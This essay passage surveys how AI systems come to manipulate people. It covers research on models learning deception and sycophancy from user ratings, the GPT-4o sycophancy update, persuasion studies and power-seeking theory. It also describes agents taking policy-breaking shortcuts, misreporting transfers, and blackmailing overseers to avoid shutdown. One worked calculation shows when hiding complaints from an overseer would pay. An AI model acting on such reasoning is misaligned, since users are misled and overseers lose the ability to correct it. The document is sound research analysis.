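A score based on ratings favours a model that encourages gameable users and is honest with everyone else. Suppose that 2% of users are gameable and give a thumbs-up only to encouragement, while the rest give one only to honest advice. A model that always gives honest advice gets a thumbs-up from 98% of users, and one that always encourages gets it from 2%. A model that can tell the groups apart gets it from everyone. This is only two percentage points better than honesty overall, but approval among gameable users rises from zero to 100%, which probably explains how training could find such a small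 overall gain.

Harm to a small group is easy to miss. If 2% of the members of a 100,000-member plan are harmed, that is 2,000 people. An auditor who read one conversation from each of 100 randomly chosen members would have about a 13% chance of missing the harmed group entirely, and could easily dismiss one or two bad conversations as chance.

Paid raters are harder to target than users because the model usually has no information about them. It can learn tricks that work on raters in general, but not which ones work on a particular rater. Users reveal a great deal about themselves when they ask for help, and a chatbot with memory stores some of it.

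### Safety data, filters and benchmarks

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to prevent these behaviours. One was to mix ordinary safety examples into every round of training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up as much as 75% of the training data, probably because general examples of refusing harmful requests contain little about a particular kind of user who rewards encouragement.

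The other was to have a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. The researchers tried a general instruction, a written set of principles, and a five-point harm scale with a strict cut-off. They also used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best.

In the therapy talk and politics settings, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, yet the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that got through. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The model learned instead to discourage users from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. Such a question contains no false statement, so users are less likely to object to it and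 the filter is less likely to catch it.

The equivalent for Ruth would be a chatbot that can't send her form and asks whether she really wants an operation so close to her daughter's wedding. If she decides to wait, the plan also saves $30,000, so a score that combined ratings with spending would reward the question both for her rating and for the savings.

Published tests did not reliably detect the change either. Training on user ratings often had no effect on the model's scores on two benchmarks for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with people at the expense of accuracy, or on one for toxic language. When only 2% of therapy users were gameable, the trained model scored the same as the original. Benchmark questions seldom contain the cues that trigger the behaviour. Adding safety data made the benchmarks more misleading, because it improved the scores of models that were still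 harmful in therapy conversations.

Testing on the kinds of conversation used in training works better, but usually only the developer can do this. Even then, the judging models detected open encouragement of drug use more reliably than subtle discouragement.

These experiments have serious limits. No real person took part, and the models that played the users may reward flattery more consistently than people do. The main model had 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Williams and colleagues found similar effects in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, but commercial chatbots were already much larger. The main experiments also used conversations of only one or two turns. The researchers tried up to ten, but training became too unstable to show more harm than in the shorter conversations, so the results are little evidence about slow influence. Still, they add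 to the evidence that a short planning horizon is not enough to prevent manipulation.

The argument for taking the results seriously depends mainly on the 2% experiment. Because of that experiment, one need only believe that a few people, rather than most, reward encouragement to take drugs, and that something in their messages distinguishes them.

### Training models to win customers, voters and readers

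Companies may also train models on what people do after reading a message. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) simulated this for sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. The models worked from real product descriptions, candidates' biographies and news articles, with 1,024 of each for training and another 1,024 for testing.

For every product, candidate or article, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini played 20 readers, each with a different biography, and said which message each reader preferred. One method trained the model to imitate the message most readers preferred, along with the reasoning the model had written beforehand. A second method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict the readers' comments.

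After training, El and Zou compared each model with its original version. They also had GPT-4o check the messages for problems, including claims unsupported by the source material. The results for text feedback are below. Winning 50% of contests would mean no improvement.

| Task | Model | Contests won against its original version | Deceptive messages before training | Deceptive messages after training |
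|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases. In one sales pitch, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention that material. In a post about a bombing, it gave the death toll as 80 when the article reported at least 78. Populist language in election messages and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts also became more common in both models. These changes occurred even though the models were instructed to stay truthful.

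The strongest evidence comes from Qwen's social media posts, where the share containing false information almost tripled and readers preferred the new posts. But Llama won more contests on the same task while becoming more accurate, so competing for readers does not always require falsehood. Qwen's sales pitches became more deceptive but did not sell noticeably better.

The rise in misrepresentation in Llama's sales pitches may be noise. GPT-4o checked the messages three times and twice found the same rate before and after training, 2.54%, so the whole increase comes from the remaining check. In their abstract, El and Zou report this as a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing and pair it with a 6.3% gain in sales, which comes from the other training method. They also pair a gain for Llama in elections with a rise in disinformation for Qwen. The "sales" are choices between two pitches, with no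 option to buy nothing.

When El and Zou repeated the experiment with readers defined by age, income and similar traits instead of biographies, misrepresentation and populism rose again. Disinformation in election messages did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

Real people shared the simulated readers' taste in sales pitches, preferring the trained Llama's product descriptions to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). This supports using simulated readers to predict which pitch will sell. It does not show that people would keep rewarding false claims once the product arrived, and El and Zou suggest that training on real customers might produce less deception because some of them would recognise false claims.

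Some safeguards already exist. When El and Zou tried to train an OpenAI model on the election task, the company's system rejected the job because of its subject. They found no comparable barrier for sales or social media.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

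This is the real case closest to the simulations by Williams and colleagues, although the effect of the new reward is much harder to isolate. OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and it called its explanation an early assessment. It did not publish an experiment that removed the new reward and left everything else the same.

Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update looked fine, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test appeared to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was the wrong decision.

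*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes the A/B test in more detail. Engineers had made many versions of the update and kept the handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety. Four employees said that when users tried these, they preferred the replies of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, the company treated the rate at which users returned as an important measure.

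If the groups were assigned at random, the test measured influence on behaviour, because HH led more people to return than the other versions did. It could not show why they returned, since a return rate includes everyone who comes back, whatever their reason. An OpenAI spokesperson told the newspaper that people come back because ChatGPT is useful. Some surely do, but others may return because the chatbot agrees with them.

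OpenAI restored the version it had released in March, but Sam Altman, its chief executive, said that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases can't show how many people would have had a crisis anyway. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report that a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and MIT found the worst social and mental outcomes among those who used ChatGPT most. This could be because heavy use harms people, because unhappy people use chatbots more, or both.

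In its first response, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This amounts to lengthening the planning horizon, which should reduce flattery that users soon find irritating but may not reduce flattery they come to depend on.

Fortune (2026) reported that 0.1% of ChatGPT users, perhaps 100,000 people, still chose GPT-4o every day when OpenAI prepared to retire it in February 2026, and that users protested partly because its successor seemed cold. Satisfaction data can't show whether they were loyal because the model had changed what they wanted from a chatbot or because it had suited them from the start.

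OpenAI released GPT-5, a less validating model, in August 2025. Two months later, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users and circulated a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

### What the company wanted and what training produced

OpenAI wanted a default personality that people would find more intuitive. It did not intend to make the chatbot sycophantic, and its published guidelines prohibited sycophancy. But training rewarded replies that users liked, and some users liked flattery. The A/B test then favoured a version that already flattered people. Choosing among a handful of finished versions could hardly have created such a detailed pattern of behaviour, so most of it must have come from training.

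The last step was a decision by OpenAI's staff rather than something the model learned. Expert testers had given warnings, but the figures from users were good, and the staff trusted the figures. They did not intend to manipulate anyone.

Neither OpenAI's account nor the newspaper's gives evidence that GPT-4o itself pursued approval as a goal. A model can flatter people without any plan to win them over, because training has made flattering replies more likely. The letter that members misread as a refusal worked in the same way.

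Williams and colleagues looked for signs of planning by letting a trained therapy model write its reasoning in a scratchpad that the user could not see. With gameable users, it almost always justified its harmful advice as for their own good, sometimes by misreading what they had written. It was often willing to deceive them for what it described as their benefit. In rare cases, its reasoning was openly harmful and did not mention the user's welfare.

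There are good reasons to doubt that the model was manipulating users strategically, even though its written reasoning resembles strategic manipulation. Williams and colleagues trained the model on its replies alone, without any written reasoning, so such reasoning can't have produced the rewarded behaviour. The model may have learned the behaviour first and generated plausible excuses for it when asked to think aloud. Other research has also found that a model's written reasoning does not always match what determines its answer. Williams and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about the model's intent.

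El and Zou's set-up differs in this respect. Their models wrote down their thoughts before each message, and training reinforced the thoughts that came before winning messages. Because exaggeration wins, training could reinforce reasoning that favours it, even though the instructions called for honesty. Such training may select for something much closer to planning, but El and Zou did not examine whether theirs had.

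### Patterns in real conversations

Williams and colleagues assume in their simulations that some real users reward replies that are bad for them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on this from 1.5 million consumer conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect privacy, a language model classified the conversations and summarised common patterns.

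They looked for disempowerment, which they define as having false beliefs about reality, making value judgements that are not authentically one's own, or acting against one's values. Since a transcript seldom reveals what someone really values, they mostly measured potential disempowerment. For example, a conversation has severe potential to distort a user's view of reality if the chatbot confirms her delusion that the government is plotting against her.

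This happened in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The other severe forms, in which people let the chatbot make their moral judgements or personal decisions, were rarer still. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some form of disempowerment, compared with about 5% of those about health and wellness and less than 1% of those about software.

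The chatbot distorted reality mostly by agreeing with people, not by inventing facts. In a typical case, a user described a suspicion, asked for confirmation, got it and came back with a larger one. In other conversations, people repeatedly asked what to text a partner and apparently sent the chatbot's wording unchanged.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief and acted on it, for instance by ending a relationship. In 0.018%, users had acted in ways that did not fit their values, such as sending a message the chatbot wrote and then regretting it. Most of those who acted on distorted beliefs expressed no regret, so complaints would be a poor way to find them.

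These rates are probably too low, because many people would never return to tell the chatbot what happened. But they could be too high as a measure of influence, because someone who arrives convinced that her relatives are spying on her might have confronted them without any encouragement. The study had no comparison group, so it can't separate what Claude caused from what would have happened anyway. The classifier was also approximate. Over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels.

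In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. A model trained on users' ratings would therefore get some reward for replies that could disempower them. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which predicts the reply people would prefer and supplies the reward in training. Its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, but it sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher.

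This makes it considerably more plausible that real users give gameable feedback, but it does not establish that the ratings caused Claude's behaviour. The people who rate conversations may be unusual, and some may have good reasons to want a decision made for them. Disempowerment potential in the rated conversations also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025, but a change in who gave feedback could explain this as easily as a change in the models.

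### How persuasive language models have become

An incentive to influence people matters more if the system is good at influencing them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how well AI systems persuade people in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the experiments on political attitudes, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed the proposal by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation took 14 minutes. Control groups chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

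| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion, compared with control | Points by which AI did better |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for hours, and they could win up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. No individual persuader in the first two experiments had a higher estimated effect than the AI average.

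Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it provides. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, the number of checkable claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were very poor at telling which persuaders were making things up.

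If false claims persuade as well as true ones, a score that counts only sales rewards both equally. This could help explain why some of El and Zou's models added details that were not in the product description, although their experiment did not test this explanation.

The final experiment measured how much of a £1 bonus people chose to donate to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to canvassers from a fundraising firm. The canvassers raised donations by about 7 pence per person compared with the control group, and Claude raised them by about 21 pence.

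The persuasion experiments do not show that chatbots have an incentive to persuade, because Hackenburg and colleagues told the AI systems to persuade people and which strategy to use. An ordinary chatbot may have the same ability but get no reward for using it to change someone's political views. The small models trained by Williams and colleagues did have an incentive to mislead users, and they learned to do so although nobody had told them to persuade anyone. The persuasion experiments are better understood as giving a lower bound on performative power, which is the most that a firm could change people by its choice of action. For the paid volunteers in these studies, this lower bound was about 13 points per conversation.

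When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

This may discourage a business that talks to someone once before an election, but a health plan can send another message every week. And if the request from Ruth's surgeon expires after 90 days, her doubt only needs to last until then to save the plan the price of the operation that year.

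## Instrumental convergence and people as obstacles

The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained on users' ratings learned to mislead people because misleading replies happened to earn more reward. A system that plans ahead could instead mislead people because it predicts that changing what they believe or do would raise its score. That change would be an instrumental goal, something an agent pursues because it helps to reach another goal.

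Since at least 2008, writers on AI risk have argued that many different final goals make the same few instrumental goals useful. They call this instrumental convergence. If they are right, software with a harmless aim may still treat people as obstacles.

### The argument for the care-cost system

For a planner that decides what to send to Ruth, the argument has four premises:

1. Members' choices affect spending.
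2. Steering those choices would lower expected spending.
3. The planner's model of members is good enough to predict this, and the planner has an action that would do the steering.
4. No other available action does better, and no rule or penalty stops this one.

If all four hold, a planner that minimises spending will steer members.

The first premise is hard to dispute, since the plan keeps $30,000 if Ruth cancels her operation. The second does not always hold, because a clumsy message might make her more determined to have it, or lead her to get a second opinion from another surgeon, which the plan would also have to pay for.

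The third premise leaves out systems such as the A/B test of letters, which can influence members without a model of them. But a system that reasons can find kinds of influence that nobody has tried.

The fourth premise is the easiest for designers to change. Suppose Ruth has an 80% chance of going ahead with her operation, which makes its expected cost $24,000. The planner can send her one message. A false claim about how many patients regret the operation would lower the chance to 70%, and an honest account of physiotherapy would lower it to 72%. The false claim would save $3,000 and the honest account would save $2,400, so the planner sends the false claim.

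Suppose there is a 2% chance that a regulator fines the plan $40,000 for the false claim, and the score includes fines. The expected fine is $800, so the false claim saves only $2,200 and the planner sends the honest account. The planner still steers Ruth, but in a way she could accept. A ban on misleading messages would have the same effect if the software enforcing it could recognise all of them, but the filters in the experiments by Williams and colleagues missed some.

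### The general thesis

The argument about Ruth concerns one system with a known score, while the general thesis covers agents whose goals nobody knows. An early statement of the thesis is Stephen Omohundro's 2008 paper *The Basic AI Drives*. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) quotes Omohundro's opening example, a chess-playing robot that resists being switched off, breaks into other machines to copy itself, and acquires resources without regard for anyone's safety. Its designers programmed none of this, but each step would help it win at chess. Omohundro described such drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

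In 2012, Nick Bostrom argued more precisely that some instrumental values would raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His examples were self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, notes that many, if not all, of these are forms of power, in the sense of an ability to achieve one's goals.

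An agent could manipulate people as a means to the instrumental goals Bostrom lists, because people can switch it off, change its goal or keep resources that it could use. Manipulation is not itself on his list.

Bostrom's sentence moves from what would help an agent to what the agent will do. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the two claims and adds a third:

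- Goal realisation: certain things would help agents with many different goals to achieve them.
- Goal pursuit: many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic goal pursuit: many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An agent with several goals may likewise pass up something useful. But this reply is weaker for a system with a narrow objective. The care-cost system's score includes nothing comparable to Thorstad's concern for others, so the software would have such a concern only if someone had added it or it had acquired one in some other way.

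### Counting the outcomes

Several researchers have tried to prove the general thesis mathematically. The best-known attempt is *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Alexander Turner and colleagues.

An agent can choose either a single outcome or a group of three outcomes from which it can pick later. The value of each outcome under the agent's goal is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, so each of the four is equally likely to be the best. An agent that wants the best outcome will therefore choose the group of three with probability 3/4. If the single outcome is being switched off, three quarters of such agents will avoid it.

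Turner and colleagues do not assume that the values are independent. They start with any assignment of values to outcomes and consider every way of rearranging it. Four different values can go to four outcomes in 24 ways, and 18 of these put the highest value in the group of three. When they say that "most" goals favour an option, they mean most of these rearrangements.

Their theorems apply to agents that move through a finite set of states and collect a reward in each, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ. They define the power of a state s as

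Power(s) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

V\*(s) is the most discounted reward the agent can collect starting from s, and E averages over the goals it might have. R(s) is the reward for s itself. The formula subtracts it because power concerns only what the agent can do next. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. In the small case, if values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 and the agent stays forever in the outcome it picks, the option with three outcomes has a power of 0.75 and the option with one has 0.5.

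Turner and colleagues prove that if one state's possible futures include a relabelled copy of another's, the first state has at least as much power as the second for most rearrangements. They also prove that moving towards the larger set of futures tends to be optimal if the two sets lie in separate regions that the agent can enter only through that choice. Thorstad illustrates this with an agent that can enter one of two rooms or shut down permanently. The right-hand room offers slightly more freedom of movement than the left-hand one, so for most goals the right-hand room is the better choice, and either room is better than shutting down.

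### What the count leaves out

Ruth's case shows that counting outcomes is of little use once the goal is known. Suppose the plan must next either commit her to the operation or rule it out for the year, leaving physiotherapy, painkillers or no treatment. A goal drawn at random would favour ruling it out with probability 3/4. But the plan's goal isn't random. If the plan is scored on keeping spending low, ruling out the operation is certainly best, because the operation costs the most. If the score were her mobility a year later and the operation promised the most improvement, an optimiser would choose the operation, even though it is only one of four outcomes.

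Thorstad makes a similar point about agents in general. Suppose an agent's values make shutting down its best option. Most rearrangements of those values would make it avoid shutdown, but the agent acts on the values it has. The rearrangements matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them, and the theorem does not establish that. In an earlier working paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad also objects that such theorems assume almost nothing about how people design AI systems. A theorem about goals chosen without judgement shows at most that designers should use judgement when choosing goals.

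The count also depends on how the modeller divides up the outcomes. If Ruth's surgeon offers four dates and each counts as a separate outcome, the operation has four of the seven outcomes, so a random goal favours it with probability 4/7. Thorstad's version of this problem replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour going there. Either designers can make agents safe by offering them Dreamland, or a sophisticated agent would value all of Dreamland's states much alike and the count was never a good guide. The second answer seems right to me for both Dreamland and shutdown, because outcomes that are alike in everything an agent values should not count separately.

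The theorems also describe optimal policies, the best possible behaviour for a given reward, and trained systems may behave differently. As Clark notes, Turner himself has since argued that trained policies do not optimise reward. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) extend the analysis to goals a system might learn in training. They argue that an agent with such a goal is likely to avoid shutdown in new situations, but they assume that training produces some goal consistent with the rewards, and they report no experiment.

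### What the critics accept

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow examined the thesis in 2024 by asking what an agent with randomly selected desires would tend to choose. He found that such an agent would be biased towards certain choices, but not guaranteed to make them. According to Thorstad's summary, these biases favour keeping options open, keeping one's present goals and leaving less of the future to chance. Gallow found no bias towards survival, and concluded that an agent is no more likely than not to make choices that promote it. He also pointed out that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options by leaving fewer other agents to interact with.

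Tarsney is more sympathetic to the thesis. He represents an agent's choices as a tree that ends in a finite set of outcomes, and models ignorance of its goals by ranking those outcomes at random. He concludes that the thesis contains "at least an element of truth", because power is useful for most goals. But it may not predict much, since an agent's options often can't be ranked by power without knowing its goals. For instance, if the health plan offered its software either more data about members or a larger budget for messages, which option gave it more power would depend on what its score rewards. Tarsney expects the thesis to predict better for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, which would help with almost any goal.

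Thorstad also doubts that developers will build badly misaligned agents. He told GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. GPT-4o refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence about behaviour, because a model can describe the right action and still be trained out of taking it, as happened to the small model that Williams and colleagues trained on users' ratings.

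These objections are strongest against predictions of catastrophe. Thorstad accepts that most people sometimes pursue money and other forms of power, and he asks for a further argument that AI agents would do so at humanity's expense. An optimiser need not go that far to talk Ruth out of an operation with a message.

### The value of managing an overseer

Clark replies to Gallow by leaving random goals out of the argument. He starts with an agent that has a particular goal, needs time to achieve it, and has overseers who can stop it. If the agent regards their intervention purely as a loss, a higher chance of intervention lowers what it can expect to achieve. Other things being equal, it would therefore do better if they were less willing to intervene.

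Clark compares four responses to this risk: complying, becoming indispensable, influencing the overseers, and removing them. A response gains the following amount over compliance:

R = qΔ − c − p(d′ − d)

Here d is the expected loss from ordinary oversight, and Δ is how much of that loss the response recovers if it works, which happens with probability q. Attempting the response incurs a loss of c. With probability p, it also provokes an intervention that would not otherwise have happened and that carries an expected loss of d′.

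Suppose the care-cost system would save the plan $10 million this year, but there is a 5% chance that the medical director will switch it off, which would forfeit $4 million of the savings. The expected loss d is $200,000. The system could spend $20,000 on reports that hide members' complaints from her. These have a 40% chance of working, in which case they halve the risk and recover $100,000. They also have a 3% chance of discovery, after which she would switch the system off at once and forfeit $5 million. The gain is

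0.4 × $100,000 − $20,000 − 0.03 × ($5,000,000 − $200,000) = −$124,000

so compliance is better. If the chance of discovery were only 0.1%, hiding the complaints would gain $15,200. In both cases the system would benefit from a less watchful director, but only in the second does it benefit from trying to make her so. Clark accepts this limit, and concedes that a direction without a magnitude yields "an incentive, not a prediction".

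The argument also fails for an agent that expects its overseers to correct its mistakes. If the director often spots errors that would have cost the plan money, a system that took this into account could have a reason to keep her well informed. Clark conjectures that deployed agents treat oversight as pure loss by default, but acknowledges that the question is open and that current evidence counts against the conjecture.

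Clark also argues that a goal of human welfare might not remove the incentive to mislead overseers. Such a goal rules out killing everyone, but if it simply adds up everyone's welfare, it gives little weight to harm done to a few overseers. Clark puts the number of people who oversee frontier AI at roughly 20,000 out of 8.1 billion, or about 2.5 in every million, so the total would hardly change even if manipulation destroyed all of their welfare. This argument depends on counting only the overseers' loss. If living under unaccountable software is itself bad for everyone it governs, the loss is no longer small.

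Clark also tested whether current models can follow the reasoning. He gave eight models the premises without mentioning the literature. In 60 of their 79 answers, the model concluded that the agent had a reason to make intervention less likely or less damaging, and six of the eight models completed the whole derivation in most of their answers. These results support the claim that such a system could recognise the incentive, but they are not evidence that a deployed one would act on it. A single AI model scored the answers. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and Clark revised it with panels of AI models.

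### Users and overseers

The care-cost system's influence on Ruth does not depend on the general thesis of instrumental convergence. The system's actions can affect her decision, and her decision affects its score, which is enough to give it an incentive to influence her. None of the four premises is about survival, power or what most goals have in common. Even if Gallow, Tarsney and Thorstad are all right, the false claim about regret would still save $3,000.

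The general thesis matters when the score gives a system no direct reason to influence anyone. The software that negotiates the price of bandages gains nothing by changing members' minds. But if a manager might replace it next month, and its score counts savings over several years, it could gain by making her reluctant to replace it. A diagram would show this path only if it included the manager's decision as well as bandages, suppliers and prices.

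The two arguments therefore tend to concern different people. Ruth's choices affect how well the plan scores, while the manager's choices determine whether the software keeps running. Examining a system's score and available actions is usually a better way to predict whether it will influence its users than relying on a claim about all intelligent agents. However, someone has to repeat the analysis for each system.

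### Losing options without any power-seeking

People may also lose control over their lives to systems that seek no power and do what their users ask. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) argues that a system which aims to satisfy people's intentions can gradually change those intentions. Predictable people with simple goals are easier to satisfy, so simplifying what people want may be easier for an optimiser than helping them with something difficult.

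By agency, Mitelut and colleagues mean the future availability of goals that would be good for a person and that she could achieve. Their basic measure adds up the values of these goals:

F = f(g₁) + f(g₂) + … + f(gₙ)

The function f reflects both how much a goal would contribute to Ruth's long-term well-being and how able she is to achieve it. Suppose her goals of gardening, travelling and walking her dog have values of 4, 3 and 3, for a total of 10. A treatment plan that raises gardening to 9 but lowers the other two to 1 each would increase the total to 11, even though it would leave her barely able to travel or walk her dog.

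Mitelut and colleagues therefore propose a penalty factor that multiplies the new value of any goal that has declined. If the factor is zero, travelling and walking the dog add nothing to the total because both have declined. The total falls to 9, so the treatment plan counts as a loss of agency. The result depends heavily on the factor, which someone has to choose.

They also simulated people choosing among several options with the help of a system that recommends actions. The system used temporal-difference learning, which updates estimates of long-run reward after each step. Two features were enough to produce a loss of agency: the options differed in how much people liked them and how likely they were to succeed, and each recommendation affected how much the person valued the recommended option afterwards.

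These features can form a loop. If physiotherapy succeeds slightly more often than other treatments, the system recommends it more and members come to value it more, which can lead the system to recommend it even more. Other options can drop out of consideration even though nobody has forbidden them. In the simulations, differences that arose by chance could also grow this way. The recommendations were truthful and non-coercive, yet they could drastically change people's values even when their influence was 10 to 100 times weaker than other influences.

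The simulation shows that people can lose options even when no agent treats them as obstacles. It does not show how often this happens, because Mitelut and colleagues built in the effect of recommendations on values. A person may also drop options because she has learned that they don't suit her. Telling this apart from a loss of agency requires knowing whether she could still choose those options if she wanted to, and how her preferences would have developed without the recommendations.

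### When the permitted route is blocked

Unlike Clark's reasoning test, *Instrumental Choices*, by Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, tested what models do. It gave ten models ordinary office and computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that broke a policy but would help complete the task. In one task, the model had to keep a cloud service running on too small a budget, and could take credits from another team without the required approval. In others, the model could tamper with the controls that were about to shut down a machine it was using.

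Each of the seven tasks had eight versions, and each model attempted every version three times, making 1,680 runs in total. The versions differed in features such as whether the policy clearly forbade the shortcut, how much was at stake and whether the official procedure could succeed. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues scored the final state of the computer system rather than the model's stated reasons. They had reason to be careful, because earlier tests had reported high rates of resistance to shutdown, and a later analysis attributed much of it to ambiguous instructions.

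The models took a shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%). Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took none. Three of the seven tasks accounted for 73 of the 86. Some conditions also had a much larger effect than others.

| Change to the task | Change in the rate of shortcuts |
|---|---|
| Blocking the official procedure | Up 15.7 percentage points |
| Permitting the shortcut | Up 6.2 points |
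| Making the policy vague | Up 4.8 points |
| Saying that success was critical | No comparable rise |
| Making a permitted shortcut useless for the task | Down 7.6 points |

The last row suggests that models took shortcuts partly because the shortcuts were useful. Models usually tried the official procedure first and deviated only when it failed. When the cloud budget was still 500 credits short, GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team, whereas GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

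A small follow-up tested the two Gemini models on the three tasks with the most shortcuts, with the official procedure blocked. The models took shortcuts in 13 of 18 runs. This fell to 4 of 18 when they were reminded to report problems instead of breaking policy, and also to 4 of 18 when they had an approved way to record that the task was blocked. This suggests that a health plan's agent told to cut spending by 10% is more likely to break rules if permitted means can save only 4%, and less likely if it can report that the target is out of reach. The extrapolation is tentative because none of the tasks involved patients or persuasion.

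Some runs did involve misleading the person who would read the result. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, described an unauthorised transfer as a "finance-approved credit transfer". This could give a user a false belief, as a chatbot does when it claims to have sent Ruth's form. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent strategic planning against users' interests. They also caution that shortcuts alone do not confirm the instrumental convergence thesis, and that their tests covered only short tasks and had no live users.

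### Agents that put pressure on people

In a 2025 study of agentic misalignment by Lynch and colleagues, models worked as agents in fictional companies and faced shutdown or replacement. According to Clark, several chose blackmail or other hostile actions against the overseers who could shut them down. The researchers designed the scenarios to create this conflict, so the results show what the models could do under pressure, not how often they would do it in ordinary work. In March 2026, Hopman and colleagues tested agents for self-preservation and related behaviour in more realistic settings. According to Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, the rates were low and highly sensitive to prompts encouraging the model to act independently.

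The models blackmailed their supervisors, not customers who depended on them for a service. In the health plan, the supervisors' counterpart is the medical director rather than Ruth. The blackmail tests are therefore poor evidence that the care-cost system would threaten a patient, but they are relevant to whether an agent might act against someone in its way.

Sometimes the user and the overseer are the same person. Someone who pays for an AI personal assistant relies on its advice and can also cancel it. If the developer scores the assistant on how long customers stay, cancelling lowers the score and ends the assistant's chance to raise it. The assistant would therefore score higher by making customers reluctant to leave, whether or not most other goals would give it the same incentive.

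## Goal drift

A system that influences people to improve its score is still pursuing the goal its owners gave it, even if they did not foresee how it would do so. But an agent can also gradually depart from its assigned goal, which researchers call goal drift.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) studied goal drift in language model agents in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*. The model's parameters stay fixed while such an agent works, but its context fills with the agent's past actions and other people's messages. Arike and colleagues judged drift by the agent's behaviour and made no claim about its internal states.

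### Drift and three other faults

Suppose the health plan wants to keep its members healthy at a reasonable cost. Drift is only one of several ways its software could fail to do this.

| Fault | What goes wrong | The care-cost system's version |
|---|---|---|
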